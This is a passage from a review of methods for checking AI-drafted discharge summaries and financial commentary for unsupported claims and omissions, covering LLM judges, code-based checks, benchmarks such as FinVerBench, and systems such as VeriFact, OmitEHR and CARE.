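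The covenant waiver is this kind of fact. "Revenue grew by 5%" and "margin fell to 10%" are headlines, while the waiver helps an investor judge how much the fall matters. Asking the model to preserve caveats and comparisons reduced the rate of changed judgements from 31.5% to 21.2%, without making the summaries noticeably longer. That is a useful gain, but the rate is still about three times that from rereading. The readers in this study were models, so human investors might react more or less strongly.

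There is less research on invented causes. *Auditable by Construction* (2026) describes a system designed to link each explanation to its evidence, but could not test that feature on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, because the set includes no commentary. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) gives an example from outside finance, in which GPT-5 nano had to explain why a person's mood was low one day. The model wrote that sleep and activity did not obviously account for it, then suggested causes that the phone and sensor records did not support. A model could easily make the same mistake when explaining the invented company's fall in margin, for which the records give no cause.

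The tone of a text can change while its numbers stay the same. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) used a language model to rewrite chief executives' presentations in different styles while preserving the financial figures. The invented company's draft could likewise read "Revenue grew strongly to 420m, with profit easing to 42m" or "Profit fell by an eighth despite higher sales". Both versions would pass a check of the numbers because their figures are correct.

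Tone may matter even more when another model reads the commentary. Khaybullina (2026), in *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, gave six small models artificial earnings announcements. For five of the models, the tone of comments with no real information influenced the forecast more than whether earnings had beaten expectations. Tone may have less influence on larger models.

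### Gaps in the financial evidence

Experts have compared complete AI-written reports with professional ones, but mostly on general quality. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), professional analysts' reports scored higher than those of AI research agents for depth, coherence and overall quality. In *FinReportBench* (Tang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), three senior financial professionals rated 75 AI-written reports, and every report received the lowest of five scores. The main complaints were about form, such as missing publisher details, poor page layout and weak presentation of sources. Fixing these problems would not prevent a report from omitting a fact such as a covenant waiver.

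Most accuracy tests check either a number the model supplies or the claims in a text, so they miss omissions. FAITH could show whether a model can calculate the company's 10% margin, but the model only fills a gap in a given sentence and never has to decide whether the margin is worth mentioning. Luo and colleagues' method would catch a false statement that the company had disclosed no waiver, but not a memo that did not mention the waiver at all. Lee and colleagues come closest to measuring omissions, but they studied very short summaries of existing commentary, not commentary drafted from accounts.

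Research memos and test outputs are also weak evidence of what companies publish after staff have edited the drafts. The Netflix story is a public case of badly wrong automated financial text, but a rule-based program produced the text from faulty data, so the case doesn't show how often a language model's mistakes survive review.

The clinical evidence is stronger on these points because the UCSF doctors counted omissions and scored harm in both the drafts and the human-written summaries. The financial studies cover far more text, and a wrong figure is easier to prove than a poor account of an illness, but none of them counts missing material facts in a comparable way or gives an error rate for human-written commentary. The share of memos with a contradicted claim (37% to 41%) is not directly comparable to the share of emergency summaries with a hallucination (42%), because the emergency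 figure includes unsupported statements that Luo and colleagues would not have counted.

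## Checking what the draft says

Before anyone signs a draft, hospitals and companies can check it claim by claim, as Luo and colleagues did with investment memos. This works for errors that add or alter information, because they leave a statement in the draft to check.

### One claim at a time

The usual check has four steps:

1. A language model splits the draft into claims that each state one thing. "Creatinine peaked at 164 and ramipril continued" becomes two claims.
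2. Software searches the source record for the passages most relevant to each claim.
3. An LLM judge decides whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or do not address it.
4. Software lists the claims that failed, ideally with the passages the judge relied on.

For the patient with pneumonia, the check might produce this:

| Claim in the draft | What the search finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
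| Creatinine peaked at 164 µmol/L | Results of 98, 164 and 121 | Supported |
| Ramipril continued | Day 2: ramipril stopped, reconsider after a blood test | Contradicted |
| The patient never smoked | Nothing about smoking | Not addressed |

When the record contradicts a claim in the draft, the claim is usually an alteration, and the doctor can correct it from the record. A claim that the record does not address is usually an addition, which the doctor has to check with the patient or delete.

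Each step can go wrong. *VeriFact* gives an example from the splitting step. One sentence in a draft listed several tests, including an ultrasound scan of the heart, and said that they showed no sign of three conditions. The software turned this into the claim that the heart scan had found no infection around the eyes, which makes no sense. Models also differ in how much they extract, and any claim they miss goes unchecked. In the tests in *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), Gemini split clinical notes into relevant and correct facts, while Llama-3 produced fewer and less consistent ones.

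The search step has particular trouble with negative statements. A single entry can prove that a patient received a drug, but "no medication given" is true only if no entry shows one. *TRACER* (2026) checked 153 claims in ten hourly reports that a model had written about hospital patients. Every claim that named a medicine had the right drug, dose, route and minute. But three reports stated that staff had given no medicine in an hour when the record showed some, and all three repeated the mistake in a later section.

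The judge also needs a rule about certainty. The instructions in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) treat certainty as part of the claim. If heart failure is only a possibility in the source, a text that states it as fact counts as contradicted, and so does a text that hedges a definite finding. Without this rule, a judge might accept "pneumonia" when the wording in the notes is "probable pneumonia".

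Developers can also ask a model to back each claim with a word-for-word quote, because ordinary software can confirm that the quote is in the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) found that the quotes were nearly always relevant to the claim but often supported only part of it. For example, the quote "ramipril stopped" would support the first half of "ramipril stopped because of kidney injury" but not the reason given.

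### How closely a judge agrees with doctors

VeriFact is one of the best-documented systems for checking a draft against a patient's records. Its developers tested it on the free-text notes of 100 patients in the MIMIC-III database. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a hospital course for each patient, and VeriFact checked both this text and the hospital course in the doctor's original discharge summary. It split every note into single facts and stored them in a searchable database. For each claim, it retrieved up to 50 facts, with the date and type of the note they came from, and Llama judged whether these facts supported the claim.

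One of the drafts described a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. The judge found support for 27 of the draft's 30 claims. According to the draft, doctors had put in a breathing tube because his septic shock was getting worse, but the notes showed they had done it for procedures. The judge also flagged a history of heart muscle disease and an episode of vomiting, neither of which appeared in the facts it had retrieved.

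To test the system, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements, with three clinicians for each. The table shows how often the labels agreed:

| Comparison | Single claims | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| System and clinicians' final label, AI-written text | 88.8% | 92.7% |
| Clinicians with each other, AI-written text | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| Clinicians with each other, doctor-written text | 73.3% | 66.6% |

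The paper suggests that the system is better at this task than the average clinician, but the comparison is uneven. The final label was a majority vote, which cancels out individual slips, so a single clinician would probably also agree with it more often than with one colleague.

High agreement is also a poor measure of how many errors the system finds, because most statements in the AI-written text were correct. Among single claims in that text that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported", agreement between clinicians was only 34%. If one clinician disagrees with two others, one pair in three agrees, so the figure suggests that most of these labels came from a lone dissenter. Without a firmer standard for what counts as an error, it is hard to measure what share of the errors in real drafts any checker finds.

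The system was also poor at telling "not supported" from "not addressed". One of its best versions never labelled a sentence in the AI-written text "not addressed". The definitions may be part of the problem, because *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the final release of the data, puts partly supported claims in the same category as contradicted ones. A reviewer should therefore not assume that the record contains a correction for a claim marked "not supported".

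Retrieving more facts improved the results more than any other change, and the results were still improving at 50 facts, the most the researchers' hardware allowed. The final study also tested judges from the Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, all of them older open models by late 2026.

In a more recent study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted and found five wrong. None of the five was made up. One, for instance, gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute where the guideline has 170. The researchers estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. At that rate, a discharge summary with 30 accepted claims would contain about one undetected error on average. Patient records are longer and messier than guidelines,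 so the rate for discharge summaries could be higher.

In the same study, disagreement between two judges was a useful warning sign. Three of the 11 claims on which they had disagreed were wrong, compared with two of the 89 chosen at random. A hospital could run a second judge and ask its staff to look first at the claims where the verdicts differ.

### When the flagged claim is correct

Scout, a tool at Duke University's health system, answers staff questions about a patient from free-text notes and structured data. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and a modified version of VeriFact to check Scout's output on 70 tasks. Of the 51 claims it flagged, GPT-4.1 classed 27 as hallucinations (not supported by the chart) and 24 as inaccuracies (contradicted by the chart).

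The researchers then checked every claim in five of the outputs by hand:

| Judge's verdict | Chart supports the claim | Chart does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 170 | 0 |
| Flagged | 11 | 6 |

GPT-4.1 caught all six unsupported claims, but 11 of its 17 flags were false alarms. Two of the six unsupported claims were true but Scout had not cited a source for them, so only four flags pointed to a real mistake in the text.

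Most of GPT-4.1's flags were false, even though its false alarm rate was low. It wrongly flagged 11 of the 181 claims that the chart supported, or 6%. Supported claims outnumbered unsupported ones by 30 to 1, so even this low rate produced more false flags than there were unsupported claims. The share of flags that are false rises as drafting improves. If the outputs had contained two unsupported claims instead of six, about 11 of 13 flags would have been false.

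Five outputs are a very small sample, and probably not a typical one, since they seem to account for a third of all the flags in the 70 tasks. The hand check may also have missed errors among the 170 accepted claims. *One note in three* (2026) cites a software vendor's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the automated reviewer's extra findings could be false alarms.

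Gao and colleagues describe three causes of the false alarms. GPT-4.1 sometimes missed evidence that Scout had correctly cited, marked a reworded but accurate summary as wrong, or flagged an answer for leaving out information nobody had asked for. *Beyond Literal Summarization* describes a related problem: a check that rejects anything not stated outright counts sound medical inference as hallucination. For example, the pneumonia patient's notes might never use the words "acute kidney injury", but a doctor would infer it from a rise in creatinine from 98 to 164 within days.

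Other checks have done better. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), a model edited messages to patients to make them more empathetic, and software checked for facts the model had added. Reviewers confirmed 219 of the software's 262 flags (84%). Two urologists separately found 32 messages with possible inventions or inaccuracies, and the software had caught 29 of them. This task was easier than checking a discharge summary because the software only had to compare two short messages.

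False alarms also inflate published error rates when nobody reviews the flags. The detector in *CuraView* flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%) in discharge summaries by Meditron-7B, a small medical model. The researchers rightly call this a screening estimate, because if the flags were no more reliable than those in the Duke sample, the true figure would be about 10%.

Each flag takes time to resolve. The clinicians who labelled statements for *VeriFact* spent 1,618 hours on three sets of 13,290 labels, or about 2.4 minutes per label. At that pace, a doctor would need 41 minutes for the 17 flags at Duke. That is about eight minutes per output, close to the median of 7.8 minutes that Stanford's physicians spent on an entire discharge summary. Links to the evidence would speed this up, but a check with this many false alarms could still use up much of the time that drafting saves.

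Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore true ones. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) reviews research on alerts from hospital computers and patient monitors. In some settings clinicians overrode more than 90% of alerts, and they responded more slowly to real events when many alerts needed no action. The same could easily happen with alerts about drafts, though the research reviewed was on other kinds. A doctor who has dismissed ten false flags may also dismiss the correct one about ramipril.

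One remedy is to flag only errors that matter. *MedVAL* (2025) told its physician reviewers to record an error only if it affected clinical understanding, decisions or safety. An LLM judge with the same instruction would probably raise fewer objections to wording. But it would have to recognise which errors are serious, and that can depend on facts missing from the draft. For example, an incorrect "never smoked" looks trivial in a summary about pneumonia if the summary doesn't mention the patient's lung nodule.

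### Checking figures with code

Software can test many claims about structured data by calculation rather than judgment. *DOSSIER fact checking in electronic health records while preserving patient privacy* describes a system that turns a claim about a patient into a database query. To test "creatinine was 121 at discharge", such a query would look up the last creatinine result before discharge. The language model writes the query without access to the private record.

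Eida and colleagues used the same idea to check their models' statements about small tables. GPT-5.5 made up 100 tables of 15 rows each. The model under test wrote 20 statements about each table, then a short Python program to check each statement. While writing the programs, it was shown the column names but not the values, so that it couldn't tailor a program to the answer. For "Most people over 70 are self-employed or retired", the program counts the people over 70, counts how many of them are self-employed or retired, and returns "true" if that is more than half.

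People then labelled 2,400 statements as true or false, covering 30 tables for each of four models. The programs' results matched the human labels for 91.2% of the statements, ranging from 79.7% for the smallest model to 97.5% for GPT-OSS 120B. By those labels, the programs caught all but 39 of about 477 false statements, a recall of 92%, and wrongly rejected 172 of about 1,923 true ones, a false alarm rate of 9%.

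The failures came from the programs' logic. Some treated "most" as "all", so they marked a statement false if they found a single exception. Others rejected "X or Y" when only one was true, and at least eight returned "false" after reporting no violations. Developers can look for such faults by running a program on cases with known answers, which is much harder to do with a judge's opinion.

To test "margin fell by 2%" in the company's draft, a program would calculate the percentage change from 12% to 10%, which is (10 − 12) / 12 = −16.7%. The claim fails because this doesn't match the stated 2% fall.

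The weak point is the translation from words into a formula. If the model that writes the program treats "2%" as two percentage points, the program calculates 10 − 12 = −2, and the incorrect sentence passes the check.

Software can also check that figures fit together. Revenue of 420m and operating profit of 42m imply operating costs of 378m. If the draft swaps two digits and gives costs of 387m, revenue minus costs is 33m instead of 42m, so at least one of the three figures is wrong. Once software has extracted the figures, this check needs no language model, but it assumes that the draft includes all operating costs.

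Calculation made a large difference in a test at BMO, a Canadian bank. *LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks mortgage applications against the bank's rules, and tests it on about 1,000 scanned documents, such as tax forms and bank statements. For a rule that involves arithmetic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a formula and a separate program calculates the result. The system then uses a second prompt to check that the formula matches the rule, and tries again if it doesn't.

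The system gave wrong answers on 7% of what the researchers call constrained arithmetic checks. The error rate rose to 56% when they removed the separate calculation, and to 66% when they instead gave the model page images without the extracted text and layout. Correct arithmetic was therefore of little use if the model took its figures from the wrong place. Even the complete system failed on 28% of rules that required several steps of logic, most of which a calculator cannot help with.

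### Errors planted in financial statements

A company might also ask a model to review a set of accounts as a whole. Panda's benchmark, FinVerBench, tests whether models can tell consistent accounts from inconsistent ones, using the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 large US companies. To plant an error, software changes one figure, usually by 0.5% to 20%. The change may make a total wrong, create a mismatch between two statements, such as different net income figures, or make this year's opening balance differ from last year's closing balance.

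Each model received 62 sets of accounts with a planted error and 43 without. The prompt included a checklist of relationships to verify, such as whether the parts add up to a subtotal. For comparison, a conventional program checked 15 fixed relationships.

| Checker | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 51.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
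| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

The seven models in the last row flagged every set of accounts, so their perfect recall doesn't show that they can detect errors. They were right 59% of the time because 62 of the 105 sets contained an error. At a company whose accounts are nearly always consistent, almost all their warnings would be false.

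The models' arithmetic was usually correct, but they treated the benchmark's simplified accounts, which leave out many lines, as complete. For the technology company Cisco, GPT-4.1 added cash, money owed by customers and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The difference consisted of assets that the simplified accounts didn't list. Panda traced 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms to harmless discrepancies like this one.

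The checklist probably encouraged this mistake. When Panda gave the conventional program 30 relationships to check, including some that assumed complete accounts, the program's recall and false alarm rate both reached 100%. The benchmark includes another prompt that warns models about missing lines, but the study did not use it to compare the models. The table therefore shows how the models behaved with one flawed prompt and is a poor guide to which is best.

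Even the perfect score was partly due to how the errors were planted. The accounts were in whole millions or thousands, but a planted error could change $532 million to $534.66 million, and the decimals made the error easier to spot. When Panda rounded the planted figures, Claude Sonnet 4's recall fell from 100% to 79%. It still raised no false alarms, but with only 43 correct sets, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

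Planted errors can make clinical checkers look better too. Fox and colleagues tested the same judge on two sets of additions and alterations, and it scored 0.939 on errors they had constructed but 0.827 on errors chosen by physicians. To find out how a checker will perform in use, a developer needs to test it on real mistakes and on enough correct drafts to measure false alarms.

FinVerBench also shows why a company should repeat such tests when it changes models. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of the correct accounts, while its successor Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all of them.

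### What can pass every check

A claim that the record supports can still mislead. "Creatinine fell from 164 to 121" is true, but a GP who does not know it started at 98 might think the kidneys had fully recovered. The rules in *CARE* (2026) partly address this by rejecting a sentence that omits a turning point if the omission changes the sentence's clinical meaning.

An error in the record can let a false claim pass the check. VeriFact treats every note as true, including old notes with errors that someone corrected later. Copied "continue ramipril" lines could outweigh the day 2 decision to stop the drug. Some of the real errors in Scout's output also consisted of old information that newer notes contradicted, but GPT-4.1 flagged them.

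The opposite can happen when the doctor knows something that isn't in the record. If the doctor adds "hospital to book CT" to the draft but not to the notes, the check will flag a correct and important line. *VeriFact* predicts that its system's agreement with clinicians on single claims will fall from 88.8% towards 79.2% once people edit the drafts.

None of these checks detects missing facts, such as the lung nodule or the covenant waiver, because every claim they test comes from the draft. Deleting an unsupported sentence raises the share of supported claims, and writing a shorter draft can raise it too. A discharge summary that said only "The patient had pneumonia" would score 100% if the record supported it. In the *VeriFact* study, the AI-written hospital courses had a median length of 164 words, compared with 334 for the doctors'.

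## Checking what the draft leaves out

Finding an omission means asking two questions about each fact in the source record: does it belong in the document, and is it there?

| Fact in the record | Does it belong? | Is it in the draft? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mm lung nodule, repeat CT advised in three months | Yes | No | Omission |
| Creatinine peaked at 164 µmol/L | Yes | Yes | No problem |
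| Normal temperature on day 4 | No | No | Rightly left out |
| Ramipril stopped on day 2 | Yes | No, the draft says it continued | Alteration, which this check also finds |
| Loan covenant waived | Yes | No | Omission |

The second question is usually easier, because the checker knows what to look for. The first calls for judgement, and models make that judgement inconsistently. Fox and colleagues had two generations of one model grade the importance of the same 171 details from medical consultations. The two sets of grades had an agreement score of only 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

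The researchers then wrote a grading guide. A fact is "critical" if getting it wrong could change what the next clinician does or remove a safeguard, such as an allergy warning or a reminder to follow up. The lung nodule is critical because leaving it out removes the reminder to repeat the scan. A fact is "supporting" if losing it would only weaken the record, and "peripheral" if losing it would have no plausible consequence. With this guide, two models from different companies reached an agreement of 0.66. The earlier test used different models and facts, so the guide may not explain the whole improvement.

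### Asking whether anything is missing

The simplest check is to give an LLM judge the record and the draft and ask whether anything important is missing. AbsenceBench, the test with deleted lines, gave an early reason to doubt this would work. According to Fox and colleagues, models in that test were very good at spotting inserted text, but their scores fell by an average of 57% on removed text. Marking where text had been removed helped the models, but a hospital can't do this without already knowing what is missing.

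To test clinical notes, the researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a complete note and a copy with one planted error. The error was an omission in 298 pairs and an addition or alteration in the other 202. The notes came from acted or invented doctor-patient consultations and contained no structured data.

Eight versions of an LLM judge then scored the notes. The versions covered every combination of three choices:

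- The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note was complete.
- It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- The software asked it once, or eight times and combined the answers.

The main measure was how often a judge gave the flawed note a worse score than the complete version, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on additions and alterations, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

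Even these low scores overstate how well the judges would do in real use, where there is no complete version of the note to compare against. When the judges saw one note at a time, the best of those with few false alarms flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Two others flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete notes.

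Changing the instructions made little difference. The researchers work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and the original instructions for its own judge said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that instruction lowered the share of omissions the judge caught from 16% to 13%. Explicitly instructing it to report important omissions raised the share to 26%, but it still flagged 12% of complete notes.

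Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. As an ordinary judge that scored notes for support and completeness, it flagged 20% of notes with an omission and only 2% of complete notes. It was still far better at finding additions and alterations than omissions, with paired scores of 0.96 and 0.68. Newer models may narrow this gap further, so a hospital would need to test the model it plans to use.

### Listing the facts first

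What helped most was to turn one open question into many specific ones. Fox and colleagues built a system that does this in four steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. About 38 facts remain per consultation.
3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
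4. Software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For the pneumonia patient, the judge would check whether the draft mentions a 9 mm lung nodule, rather than whether anything at all is missing.

This four-step system flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. A second method put similar instructions into a single prompt written by an automatic optimiser. It flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes, and cost 5 cents a note instead of 45. But its only warning is a score below 10, so the doctor must search for the problem, whereas the four-step system identifies the missing fact.

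In a smaller test on 131 omissions, giving an ordinary judge the list alone raised its paired score only from 0.57 to 0.63. Making the judge answer separately for each fact raised the score to 0.79.

If software averages those answers into a single completeness score, a hospital that monitors only that score could overlook serious omissions. Complete notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with a planted omission contained 92.9%. One missing fact among 38 barely changes the average, even if that fact is an allergy. In the smaller test, a cut-off based on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same number of false alarms.

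Both methods did better on critical omissions, catching 40% and 59% of them. They did worst when the main statement of a fact was missing but the note still mentioned it elsewhere. Of 57 such cases, the four-step system caught none and the single prompt caught four. In most of these cases, the remaining mention was under a different heading. Such omissions could still be harmful, because a GP who reads only the to-do list could miss a nodule that the summary mentions only under scan results.

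A hospital that uses a check designed for omissions still needs a separate check for false statements. The four-step system's coverage measure had a paired score of only 0.66 on additions and alterations, because adding an invented sentence doesn't remove any facts.

The main evidence that doctors agree with the system comes from one physician's review of ten notes on which the system and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician sided with the system every time without knowing which judgment came from which, but was also one of the researchers and had designed the system. The same physician graded ten of the facts that had triggered warnings, and rated only one as critical at first but six after a second look with more context. The physician considered all ten clinically important to some degree.

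### What happens to 1,000 notes

To see what these rates mean in use, suppose a hospital checks 1,000 notes, of which 300 have one important omission and 700 are complete. For the four-step system:

- Notes with an omission caught: 300 × 0.246 ≈ 74
- Notes with an omission missed: 300 − 74 = 226
- Complete notes wrongly flagged: 700 × 0.027 ≈ 19

The same calculation for the other methods gives these results:

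| Method | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of unflagged notes with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge with few false alarms | 25 | 275 | 46 | 30% |
| Ordinary judge answering yes or no, asked eight times | 127 | 173 | 225 | 27% |
| Ordinary judge using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60 | 240 | 15 | 26% |
| Four-step system | 74 | 226 | 19 | 25% |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 111 | 189 | 43 | 22% |

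The warnings from the last three methods are fairly trustworthy. For example, about four in five of the four-step system's warnings are correct. But the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that a note is complete. A note has a 30% chance of an omission before any check, and still has a 25% chance after passing the four-step system.

The rates were very different when Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 real notes from three commercial AI scribes. A panel had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and found nothing wrong in the other 174. The four-step system flagged 52% of the notes with an omission and 22% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44% of these groups. At these rates, the single prompt would catch 255 omissions in the example of 1,000 notes and wrongly flag about 309 notes.

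Some of those 309 might not be false alarms. Real notes leave out more facts than the artificial ones, and the panel may have missed or dismissed some of those omissions. When the researchers changed how strictly the panel judged, the share of notes with something to report ranged from 28% to 96.5%. After they reset the single prompt's cut-off using the real notes, it caught 32% of omissions with 5% false alarms. A hospital would need to reset the cut-off using its own documents.

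Discharge summaries would probably be even harder to check. A consultation yields about 38 facts, while the notes from a hospital stay can run to hundreds of sentences. The first step, listing the facts, would mean finding the nodule in a much longer record, and a fact missing from the list is never checked.

### Errors in the notes clinicians write

Clinicians leave things out too, so a developer who compares each draft with a clinician's note for the same case, instead of making such a list, may miss omissions. Fox and colleagues used a model to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections with transcripts of the consultations. This comparison found at least one important discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one.

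In the British notes, 56% of discrepancies were missing facts. Others were errors, unsupported statements or lost uncertainty. In one consultation, the doctor only thought the patient had a bruise, but the note recorded it as a definite diagnosis.

The 100% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because one model applied a strict standard and the British notes were meant to be brief. Many of the missing facts may have been sensible to leave out. Still, if a test treats these notes as the correct answer, a draft would sometimes gain marks for repeating a clinician's omission and could lose marks for including a fact the clinician had forgotten.

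### Learning importance from past summaries

Individual summaries may be unreliable, but thousands of them together could show what doctors usually include. Lin and colleagues based OmitEHR on this idea, developing it with 5,000 internal medicine admissions.

GPT-5-mini classified the content of 5.9% of the sentences in the free-text notes as directly stated in the clinicians' hospital courses, and another 30.5% as indirectly reflected there. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to predict which sentences would fall into either group, using each sentence's wording, note type, position in the stay and surrounding sentences.

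For a new patient, OmitEHR ranks all the sentences and keeps the top 100. A language model checks whether the draft covers each one, and OmitEHR presents the uncovered ones as possible omissions. The process takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

The researchers tested the system on hospital courses that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for 25 admissions. They compared it with a system in which GPT-5-mini judged the importance of every sentence. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions from each system without knowing which system had produced them.

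| Result | OmitEHR | All-LLM system |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with at least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The systems differed little when only the first suggestion from each was counted. OmitEHR's advantage came from its later suggestions. When clinicians rejected one of its suggestions, it was usually because the fact was unimportant, so the first of the two questions remained the harder one.

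The last row shows that both clinicians confirmed an omission in almost every draft. On Stanford's hospital unit, physicians reported omissions in only 25 of 100 drafts by the same model. The comparison is loose, because the Stanford drafts came from a staged process and the two groups may have had different ideas of what was worth reporting. But it suggests that doctors notice many more omissions when someone shows them a list of possible omissions.

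The reviewers saw each suggested fact with a short explanation, written by a language model, of how it fitted into the patient's stay, and these explanations could have influenced them. The researchers also did not deliberately include unimportant facts to see whether the reviewers would reject them.

The study did not measure OmitEHR's recall. In a separate test on 750 admissions, its top 100 sentences included only 52% of those that GPT-5-mini had linked to the clinician's hospital course. There were about 219 linked sentences per admission, so the top 100 could not include them all, and many were only indirectly related to the hospital course. A version of OmitEHR trained only on sentences whose content the hospital course stated directly put 78.5% of such sentences in its top 100.

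The training labels are also imperfect. GPT-5-mini's agreement with two clinicians was 0.45 and 0.41, compared with 0.65 between the clinicians. On the 300 sentences the clinicians labelled, OmitEHR was no better than an LLM judge at predicting which ones the hospital course reflected directly or indirectly.

### When past summaries have the same gaps

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their labels reflect clinicians' omissions. How much this matters depends on whether the omissions are occasional or habitual.

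Suppose 100 past patients had a lung nodule unrelated to their admission, and doctors mentioned it in 60 of the summaries. A model could learn that a sentence about such a nodule has about a 60% chance of belonging in the summary. That is well above the test set's average of 37% for all sentences, so the nodule could still rank highly even though the 40 omissions lowered its score.

If doctors mentioned the nodule in only ten summaries, the model would learn that it had about a 10% chance of being mentioned. The sentence about the nodule would rank below most others and might never reach the second step. The model would have learned the habit of omission that the check is supposed to correct. Rare but serious findings pose a similar problem because there may be too few examples to learn from.

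The model also cannot learn from facts that doctors write only in the discharge summary, because the notes contain no earlier sentence to label as important. The FairSumEval results showed that such facts may be common.

Lin and colleagues' MED-OMIT method lists facts from a consultation, finds those missing from the note, and weights each by how much it changes a simulated list of possible diagnoses. It doesn't rely on past summaries. The method would work well for "heart failure not excluded", but it might give little weight to the nodule, which does not alter the diagnosis of pneumonia, or to a request to stop a drug.

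A hospital could combine a few fixed rules with what software learns from past summaries about which facts matter. For instance, the software could always show the reviewer any follow-up a radiologist recommended, any medicine doctors stopped and any result still pending, however rarely past summaries mentioned them. Past summaries would help to rank the remaining facts. The studies above did not test this combination.

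### Choosing how many omissions to miss

Each of these checks needs a cut-off low enough to catch real omissions but high enough to avoid showing the doctor too many sentences. CARE, another system from Stanford, lets a hospital set a limit on missed errors and then chooses cut-offs to meet it.

*CARE* describes two checks, called controllers. One flags sentences in the draft that the source does not support, whether added or altered. The other shows the reviewer source sentences that seem important and missing from the draft. During setup, GPT-5 labels the errors in a sample of local documents, using the clinician's original summary as a guide to what is important. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then scores each sentence five times, and software averages the scores.

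For unsupported statements, the limit applies to whole documents. A document counts as a failure if it contains even one unsupported sentence that the check did not flag. Software looks for the cut-off with the fewest flags that satisfies this condition:

(failed documents + 1) / (all sample documents + 1) ≤ 0.15

At most 51 of the 350 sample documents can fail, because (51 + 1) / (350 + 1) is just under 15%. The 1 added to each number allows for the next, unseen document. If that document resembles the sample, its chance of containing an unflagged error is at most 15% on average.

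For omissions, the limit applies to the share that the check fails to show:

share missed = omissions not shown / all omissions in the document

If a draft has four omissions and the check finds three, it misses 25% of them. That figure is the same whether the missed one is the lung nodule or something much less important. CARE's developers note that they could give serious omissions more weight, but they had no clinically tested weights to use.

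This check needs two cut-offs, one for how important a fact is and one for how likely it is to be missing. Software tests up to 441 pairs of cut-offs in a fixed order, starting with the least strict, and stops at the first pair for which the true average share missed could be above 15%. Of the pairs that passed, it uses the one that shows the fewest sentences.

If the developers find no missed omissions in a sample of at least 19 documents, they can be 95% confident that the average share missed is no more than 15%. If the true average were 15%, the chance of finding none in 18 documents could be as high as 0.85¹⁸, or 5.4%. With 19 documents, that maximum falls to 4.6%, below the 5% limit.

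Setting the two cut-offs separately can break the guarantee. When the developers set the cut-off for importance first and then added one for missing facts, the average share missed rose to between 19% and 50%.

CARE met its targets on all five types of document in the study, but the amount of text it showed reviewers varied greatly:

| Source and document | Draft sentences flagged | Unsupported sentences found | Source sentences shown | Omissions found | Documents with an omission still hidden |
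|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation to visit note | 3.7 | 87.5% | 15 of 52 | 88.7% | 12% |
| Rest of discharge note to hospital course | 2.3 | 85.7% | 71 of 115 | 89.5% | 63% |
| Chest X-ray findings to conclusion | 1.2 | 82.9% | 2 of 8 | 90.4% | 3% |
| Hospital notes to discharge summary (private data) | 8.1 | 94.9% | 236 of 358 | 90.9% | 94% |
| Research article to abstract | 1.0 | 86.2% | 122 of 169 | 92.1% | 56% |

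The fourth row is closest to drafting a discharge summary. CARE had to show two-thirds of the source sentences to find 91% of omissions. Choosing two-thirds of the sentences at random would find about 66% of omissions, so CARE's selection helps, but the doctor still has much of the chart to read. Clinicians in CARE's own review study took about eight seconds per source sentence, including editing. At that pace, 236 sentences would take about half an hour. About a fifth of the sentences shown were repeats, so removing duplicates would save some of that time.

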